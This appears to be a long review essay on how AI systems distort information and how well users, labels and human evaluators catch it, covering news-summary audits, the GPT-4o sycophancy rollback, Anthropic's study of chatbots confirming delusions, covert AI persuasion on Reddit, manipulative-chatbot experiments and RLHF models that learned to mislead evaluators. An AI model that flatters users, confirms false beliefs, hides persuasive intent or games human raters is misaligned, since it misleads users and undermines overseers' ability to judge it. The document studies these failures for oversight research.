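In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the browser feature that summarises the page a reader has open. They used Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. An AI model compared each sentence of each summary with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted.

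Most of the unsupported sentences were loosely worded or added background that was usually true. Xia and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of all sentences contained invented claims, so "broadly accurate" seems a fair description of what the summaries include. But a measure based only on the sentences in a summary cannot detect an omission, which was the most serious error in the 20 AI summaries of the road accident clip. The March summary would have scored 100% if it had left out the objection and got everything else right.

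The summaries were also less partisan than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a more neutral summary, while 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. The browsers toned down 41% of articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. They toned down 35% of articles that favoured Democrats and 33% of those hostile to them.

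Nobody could see this difference in a single summary, but it accumulates across many. The sample had 835 articles favourable to Republicans and 4,203 hostile ones, or about five hostile articles for each favourable one. At the average rates, about 491 favourable and 3,253 hostile summaries would remain, or 6.6 hostile summaries for each favourable one. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express the two attitudes differently, so the difference need not come from political bias in the browsers. Even so, someone who read only the summaries would see a less favourable mix than someone who read the articles.

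*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found much worse results. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and some issue in 81%. Poor sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

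These journalists knew the subjects well, but they also work for organisations that may lose readers to AI assistants. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which created another opportunity for sourcing errors. The figures are also getting old. Between the BBC's own two rounds of tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

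For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR gave AI systems a harder test. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, and Bing's failed to debunk them most of the time.

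NPR also compared chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search results, this time counting only cases where the falsehood went completely unchallenged. Chatbots failed less often than the search results, and AI summaries failed more often. Switching from search links to an AI may therefore leave a user better or worse informed, depending on the product.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions is a good reason not to treat the results as an everyday error rate. Whether the context helps depends on how much of an answer people read. Meta AI, for example, attributed one false story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

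### Why the figures differ

The measured error rate can depend more on how errors are defined than on which AI is tested. In May 2026, the organisation Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had put to four leading chatbots. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error.

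| Audit | Task | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise an open page | A sentence the article contradicts | 2.5% of sentences |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise an open page | A sentence the article does not support | 17% of sentences |
| NPR | Answer a question about a false story | Not clearly debunking it | About 25% of chatbot answers |
| Bloomberg Government | Answer a question about elections | A factual error | 36% of answers |
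| EBU | Answer a question about the news | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% of answers |
| Bloomberg Government | Answer a question about elections | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% of answers |

The error rate depends heavily on whether one counts sentences or whole answers. In a sample that Xia and colleagues checked by hand, the summaries had about ten sentences each. If errors fell at random, 85% of such summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence (1 − 0.828¹⁰), 22% would contain a contradicted one (1 − 0.975¹⁰), and fewer than 10% would contain an invented claim. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, so the real percentages should be lower. Even so, most summaries could contain an unsupported sentence although about 83% of all sentences are supported.

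The tasks also differ in difficulty. A browser summarising an open page already has the right source. An assistant answering a question must find sources, judge them and combine them, and it can go wrong at each step. Some questions are also much harder than others. The EBU's journalists found significant issues other than sourcing problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

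The accuracy of a chatbot's answer can depend on the day, and a user who asks only once has no other answer to compare it with. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the core misinformation on its more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

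### What users can check

The journalists and fact-checkers in these audits had the sources in front of them and were looking for errors. None of the audits measured whether ordinary users noticed the same problems, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. Richard Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Those who do click may not find what they need to check the answer. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the claims in Google's AI summaries.

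Many people also see little need to check. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

### The GPT-4o update that users noticed

Many people noticed a distortion in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

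The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and training on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and it does not establish how much each change contributed.

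Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. A small group of users also tried it and seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good test results and released the model.

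OpenAI's trial with users measured whether people liked the model, so it could not have shown whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering. Participants in most of the sycophancy experiments also gave flattering chatbots good ratings, so OpenAI should have expected high ratings in either case.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

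Some users had recognised the problem because they found the compliments ridiculous, and others had tested the model for it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and said that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

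These users had advantages that most people in the experiments lacked. They remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, so they could notice the change even if they did not know how much praise an honest adviser would give. They could also compare replies with other users online. An increase in flattery spread over a year would be much harder for them to notice.

We cannot tell from the complaints how many people noticed. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them had complained, that would have been 50,000 people, easily enough to cause a public scandal. At the same rate, a trial with 5,000 users would probably have produced no complaints (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 61%).

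OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and a troubling personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It planned to let volunteers try updates early, publish fuller notes on each update's known limitations, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The new tests address a known distortion, but OpenAI also promised to take testers' vague unease more seriously, which could help with distortions that nobody has identified yet.

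### Conversations that users rated highly

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for distortion in conversations that had caused no scandal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. Anthropic gives the approximate frequencies in its own summary of the study:

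| Level | What the AI does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | 1 in 60 conversations |
| Moderate | Endorses a questionable belief, fails to challenge a misperception or gives biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |

The distortion came most often from sycophantic agreement and rarely from outright invention. In some severe cases, users described everyday events as signs that people were watching or persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for this confirmation and then built on it, so most of these conversations became more extreme.

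Severe cases are rare, at one in 1,300 conversations, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Their estimate is uncertain. If the classifier wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases. When the researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, over 95% of its labels came within one level of the human one, but a moderate case labelled severe would meet that standard. The classifier also had only the conversation to go on, so if a user describes her partner as manipulative and Claude agrees, neither the classifier nor Claude can determine whether she is right.

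The researchers also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A thumbs-up indicates that the user was satisfied, and if anything it makes a developer less likely to suspect distortion.

The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These conversations received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But when users had adopted a false belief, their ratings stayed above average. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it.

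The researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same users over time, so the results do not show that people come to regret bad messages but not false beliefs. Part of the contrast in ratings also comes from the method. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify a harmful message, so low ratings were to be expected there. They identified a false belief mainly by signs that the user had accepted it, and a user who accepts what Claude told her has no reason to give a thumbs-down. Users who discovered the truth later and never went back to say so would not appear in either group.

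The ratings nevertheless show that a user can be badly misled and remain satisfied. A user who sends an unwise message may soon learn of the mistake from an angry reply. But if she wrongly believes that her colleagues are plotting against her, she may get no such correction, especially if she takes their denials as further proof.

### Distortions that leave no report

People can also misjudge who is speaking to them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments these accounts posted and found that the AI claimed an identity in 43% of them, for example as a trauma counsellor or a member of a particular ethnic group.

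The experiment concealed that an AI had written the comments. The AI was not summarising a document, so readers had no original to compare with a comment. Even an accurate argument could mislead a reader if she gave it extra weight because a counsellor seemed to have written it. Individual readers may have been suspicious, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them after it had ended. Without that disclosure, the case might never have become public.

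The same problem affects any record of AI incidents that relies on people to report them. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 blatantly distorted answers and 10,000 subtly distorted ones. If users notice and report half of the blatant ones and 1% of the subtle ones, the record will contain 500 blatant cases and 100 subtle ones. Subtle distortions would be ten times as common but make up only a sixth of the reports. The record would also include only distortions that users had noticed, so it could not show how often users miss them.

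A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. If a chatbot stopped complimenting users but still chose one-sided facts, as in the political experiments by Rathje's group, complaints would probably fall much more than its influence. Reports can also change because different people send them. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the conversations had changed or only which users chose to rate them.

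Audits of randomly chosen outputs avoid this bias because they don't depend on user complaints. Xia and colleagues could count unsupported sentences that no reader had questioned. But auditors find only the kinds of distortion they have defined, and they don't learn what users noticed.

Measuring how often users notice errors in public use would require audits and user feedback on the same answers. If auditors found that 20% of a random sample of answers were seriously inaccurate, and users had flagged 2% of that sample as inaccurate, they would have flagged at most one in ten of the seriously inaccurate answers. The share would be lower if some flags were false alarms, but users may also have noticed errors without reporting them. A company that keeps its chatbot's answers and its users' feedback could make this comparison, and could ask a random sample of users whether anything in an answer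 had seemed wrong.

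## Experiments with labels, warnings and other aids

On-screen aids might help users notice more distortion. The simplest is a label saying that an AI produced the content. Others warn of a particular danger, state the system's purpose, mark suspicious passages or show the original.

### Labels that identify the content as AI-made

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested the effect of such labels in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label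 changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about two points.

About 95% of people who saw the label believed it. It was new information to many of them, because only 31% of people without a label thought an AI had written the message. Even so, the label did not change how accurate they thought the message was. This may have been reasonable, as the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. The word "expert" may also have offset any distrust of AI.

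Labels have had more effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-made images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the evidence. The quality of an argument about student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. The reliability of a meeting summary does depend on its source, but knowing that an AI wrote it doesn't help the reader find the false sentence.

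### Warnings about targeting and flattery

A warning can also say that the content may be designed to influence the reader. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, using political adverts that matched people's personalities. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, each person rated 15 Facebook adverts. Ten matched the person's openness to new experiences, and for five of those ten a pop-up warned that the advert might be targeted.

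On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, targeted adverts scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than the others, and the pop-up lowered their scores by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues describe this effect as practically equivalent to zero, but they treat any change of up to 0.126 points as negligible, which is more than half of the advantage that targeting gave the adverts. The warning clearly did not eliminate that advantage, but it may have reduced it. The data from the third study are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 6% to two thirds.

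Participants rated how persuasive the adverts were, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone's political views changed. Someone who learns that an advert suits her personality could reasonably agree that it is persuasive. Carrella and colleagues also point to an earlier study, *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, in which people got better at detecting targeted adverts after receiving information about their own personality. That study measured only detection, so it does not show whether the adverts then persuaded them less.

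Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that described the distortion in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no banner above the conversation. A second group saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

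The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered trust and perceived objectivity. A random person who saw one of these warnings would rate the chatbot as less objective than a random person who saw no banner about 53% of the time. Neither warning reliably made people less certain that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

The researchers decided in advance to call a warning ineffective if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The explicit warnings met this standard in only one of four comparisons, so small benefits remain possible. Because every participant used the sycophantic chatbot, the experiment does not show whether the same warnings would have reduced trust in an honest one.

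### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with disclosing the chatbot's intent. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier study.

One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same card with added text, which disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted the instructions, including the order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

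| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Reported seeing an AI label | 29.5% | 97.8% | – |
| Reported seeing an intent disclosure | – | 1.4% | 79.1% |

The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, while the intent disclosure cut it by about half.

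Nearly three in ten people in the group with no disclosure remembered a label they had never seen. Since 98% of that group knew they had talked to an AI, they may have inferred that there was a label and mistaken the inference for a memory. A company that asked its users whether they had seen a label would therefore overestimate how many had. More people recalled the label than the intent disclosure, but d′, which accounts for such false alarms, was about 2.6 for the label and 3.0 for the intent disclosure, so memories of the intent disclosure were at least as reliable.

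People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. They were also more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. They openly disagreed with it in 15.5% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% in the other groups.

The chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points. This is not necessarily a failure, and the drop in persuasion is not purely a gain, because the chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence and some of its arguments may have been good. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that in an earlier study, 62% of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate when it followed this kind of prompt. Someone who rejected everything it said would have discarded more true claims than false ones. Average opinions do not show whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones.

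Intent disclosure also works only if the operator is honest, because a dishonest one could state a harmless purpose. It also would not reveal distortions that nobody intended, such as sycophancy that arises in training.

### Flags on individual replies

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM. Unlike an intent disclosure, it shows users which parts of a reply are meant to influence them. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

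After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If they clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic (flattery, for example), and explained how it might affect them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

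People without these flags moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Allowing for chance, the flags could have removed between about half of the shift and all of it.

Before writing each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and incentive to use, and DISARM took its flags from that plan. A deployed tool would normally have no access to such a plan. The chatbot's standing instructions would not be enough to reproduce the flags, because the chatbot could choose from 17 tactics at each turn.

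Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a κ of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance (κ of 0.01 to 0.11). A better classifier may not fully solve this problem, since the same compliment could be a tactic from one adviser and sincere from another. The 78% is therefore an indication of what accurate flags might achieve, but nobody yet knows how to produce them for an ordinary chatbot.

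The experiment also can't show that the accuracy of the flags mattered. Everyone talked to the manipulative chatbot, and no group saw only the initial notice. The notice alone, or flags on randomly chosen replies, might have made people almost as cautious. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and reported less change than they felt.

People without flags rated the advice 4.3 out of 7 for bias, slightly above the midpoint, so some were probably already suspicious. With flags, the average rose to about 5.6. Only 4.6% of the messages from people with flags challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28% disputed what it said and 40% showed no resistance. These people's beliefs moved little on average, so some probably resisted without showing it in their messages.

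### Going back to the original

A reader with access to the source can check an AI's claims without knowing the AI's purpose. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Only 25% described comparing the output with other sources, and a few mentioned asking more than one AI. The question was open-ended, so others may have done these things without mentioning them.

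These are self-reports, and people may overstate how much they check. Only a minority of ChatGPT users say they open the links, and Møller's participants often skipped the relevant passage of a video that was on their screen. About 11% of Kelley's respondents said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That habit would not help with a distortion as plausible as the March decision.

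*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM show citations in the text and list the sources beside it. Users can open the sources, but the citations don't show them which sentences are most likely to be wrong, and they have to judge for themselves whether a source supports the claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) extends citations to claims about data, so that users can hover over a claim to see the analysis steps behind it.

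*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people detect errors in AI-generated answers when given different aids. In the study, 162 people judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

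The paper gives each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the answers. These figures are enough to estimate hits and false alarms. If h is the share of wrong answers that people caught and f the share of correct answers that they rejected, accuracy is 0.3h + 0.7(1 − f) and the rejection rate is 0.3h + 0.7f. Solving the two equations for each group gives:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
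|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Average time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

People with AI explanations caught far fewer errors, but their d′, a measure of how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, was only slightly lower. The explanations mainly made them readier to accept an answer. Calculating d′ from group averages gives only a rough estimate, but the estimate is consistent with the finding that overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

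This was a harsh test of AI explanations. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but participants had read that a different AI would check the answer. The AI sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead of justifying it. An AI critic that looked for errors might have helped participants more.

The researchers excluded responses where participants seemed not to have used the material, so the results describe people who did consult it. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with three paragraphs of the article, but that difference could be due to chance.

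Retrieved paragraphs are especially poor at revealing omissions, because the software searches for text that resembles the answer. A search based on "The team decided on a March launch" might well find the objection about testing. But if the meeting also discussed a safety recall that the summary left out, nothing in the summary would lead the search to it, and the reader would have to look through the transcript herself.

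Asking a second AI takes less effort than reading the source, but it exposes only errors that the two systems don't share. Suppose two assistants each leave out the objection 30% of the time. If their omissions are independent, only one summary will omit it 42% of the time, and both will omit it 9% of the time. But if both assistants tend to drop whatever got the least time in the meeting, they will usually omit it together, and their agreement will falsely reassure the reader. People may also miss real differences between two chatbots, as most of Bo's students did.

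### What the aids cost

Anything that makes people more suspicious may also make them reject faithful output. Suppose that only 5% of the answers in Irons's experiment had been wrong, and that people had caught and rejected the same shares as before. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong:

| | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Total checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 37 | 87 | 13 hours |
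| Three paragraphs | 40 | 151 | 9 hours |
| AI explanation | 20 | 18 | 7 hours |

Readers given the full article instead of AI explanations would catch 17 more errors, but they would also raise 69 more false alarms and take nearly six more hours. That would be worthwhile for checking drug doses but not for checking quiz answers. One of Kelley's respondents complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

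The respondents also preferred reminders to double-check over statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check. Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating vague warnings to people who already know AI can be wrong. Their survey measured which messages people liked, but not which ones helped them find errors.

Distrust can spread beyond the system that caused it. By the end of the DISARM experiment, participants trusted AI assistants in general less, whether or not they had seen the flags. Intent disclosure also made people find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and support stronger penalties. A health agency that openly used a persuasive chatbot to promote vaccination might therefore lose trust that a less open organisation would keep, unless the law required both to disclose their intent.

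The memory studies that Blank and Launay combined suggest that warnings need not do much harm to accurate beliefs. But neither the intent disclosure nor DISARM has been put through the equivalent test, which would use an honest adviser, so it is unknown how much harm their false alarms do.

### Why specific disclosures may work where labels fail

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their label failed because it told people almost nothing new, whereas the intent disclosure told them something they didn't know. This fits their results, since nearly everyone without a label already knew they were talking to an AI. But it doesn't explain why the label in Gallegos's experiment had no effect, since that label did tell many readers something new. Those readers needed information about whether the argument was sound, and knowing its author told them little about that.

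Specificity is not enough to make a disclosure work either. The sycophancy warning described the distortion, and the bookshop labels identified the promoted books, but neither clearly reduced the chatbot's influence. The sycophancy warning's wording may be part of the reason, because a user told that a chatbot "may" agree with her when she is wrong still has to work out whether she is wrong now. The intent disclosure stated as a fact that the chatbot was trying to change her opinion, and in which direction, so she could discount its arguments for that position.

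People may also need an earlier opinion to fall back on. In both experiments where disclosure worked well, participants had rated their belief shortly before the conversation, so they could resist by keeping to that rating. The bookshop customers had not yet chosen a book. People discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot had an earlier opinion, but the chatbot usually supported it, so distrusting the chatbot would give them no reason to change their minds.

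An experiment could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to a manipulative or an honest adviser that answers the same questions. Some participants would see only an AI label, others a warning that the adviser may try to influence them, and others a statement of the position it favours. Further groups would see flags on sentences, either in the right places or at random. Half of the participants would state their opinion before the conversation. Both advisers would make some false claims, and everyone would mark the sentences they believed were false.

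If disclosure helps by revealing the direction of the influence, stating the adviser's position should protect people much better than the vaguer warning. If people need an earlier opinion to return to, disclosure should work best for those who stated one at the start. If random flags reduce the manipulative adviser's influence as much as correct ones do, the protection comes from general suspicion, which would probably make people discount the honest adviser too. Correct flags would be worth the extra effort if they also raised d′ for the false claims.

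## Studies of human evaluators and what they mean for oversight

Labels and flags help people who are using a system. Human evaluators see its output before users do, and any distortion they miss can reach every user. Training can also make that distortion more common, because developers reward the kinds of answers that evaluators prefer.

A hypothetical example illustrates how many evaluators must notice a distortion to keep training from favouring it. Suppose evaluators compare a faithful answer with a distorted one that reads better. Those who notice the distortion always choose the faithful answer, and those who miss it choose the distorted one 60% of the time. If a fraction q notice, the distorted answer wins (1 − q) × 60% of the comparisons, which is more than half whenever q is below one in six. If those who miss the distortion choose the distorted answer 80% of the time, at least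 37.5% of evaluators have to notice. In the bookshop with the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of customers reported any bias.

### Training a model on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on rewards that imitated human approval, then tested whether people became worse at judging the answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

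| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models became barely more accurate. The evaluators spent at least as long on the answers as before, so they had not become careless. With the first kind of reward, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

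The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The time limit probably mattered too, because the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read.

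In a conference blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the result. They found that in 86% to 88% of cases, the training software had cut the text too short for the model to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the text. Arguing more persuasively was therefore almost the only way for the model to raise its score.

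When the critics gave a newer model and the reward model the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested this only on reading questions with the general reward, and did not repeat the human evaluation. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's side that many developers also shorten texts. Wen's side also says it withheld the text from the reward model to imitate human raters, who have no time to check long documents.

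The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces models this misleading, but it doesn't change the finding that people were worse at judging these particular models' answers once the models had been trained. It also suggests that rewarding answers without a clear view of the source gives a model little reason to be accurate. When Chandna and his co-authors cut and withheld the text again, their newer model learned to do little better than guess. That comparison changed what both models could see, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a poorly informed judge.

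*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating. In a test called Marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements).

Evaluators may also fail to notice when their own judgments are misreported to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the choice blindness experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials each, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected. They detected only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

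Nine participants who had not objected to any swap at the time described the trick in a later questionnaire. Their silence has the same effect on training as not noticing, because the wrong preference stays in the data. But annotation software does not normally swap people's choices, so the 9% does not estimate how often real annotators miss errors. The answers may also have been hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

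Wu then tested whether a developer would notice bad ratings. Reversing a random 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, a drop few developers would investigate. When half were reversed, choosing answers by the reward model's scores worked no better than choosing at random. But the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the pool of answers grew, so a developer watching only the scores would have seen steady improvement.

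### Professionals who check AI drafts

Professionals who review an AI's draft usually know more about the subject than paid raters, and often have the source material. For example, some doctors now review AI-written replies to patients' messages and can compare them with the medical record. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing. Many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

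Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting an AI's replies than they would spend writing their own. If so, a doctor who wants to save time has to check less thoroughly.

Frequent editing shows that clinicians read the drafts, but not that they catch the errors. A doctor might shorten a reply and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need to give them drafts with known errors and count how many remain in the replies they approve.

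Reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written text by its style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals read ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They rated the AI's replies as more readable and more empathetic, and found no significant difference in accuracy. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors', which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The experiment didn't test whether they could find mistakes, but reviewers need to know which replies came from an AI to give those replies extra scrutiny.

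### When the AI controls the evidence

A doctor can usually trust that the AI has not altered the patient's record. In 2021, the non-profit Alignment Research Center described a harder case in its report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to reveal information its overseers lack.

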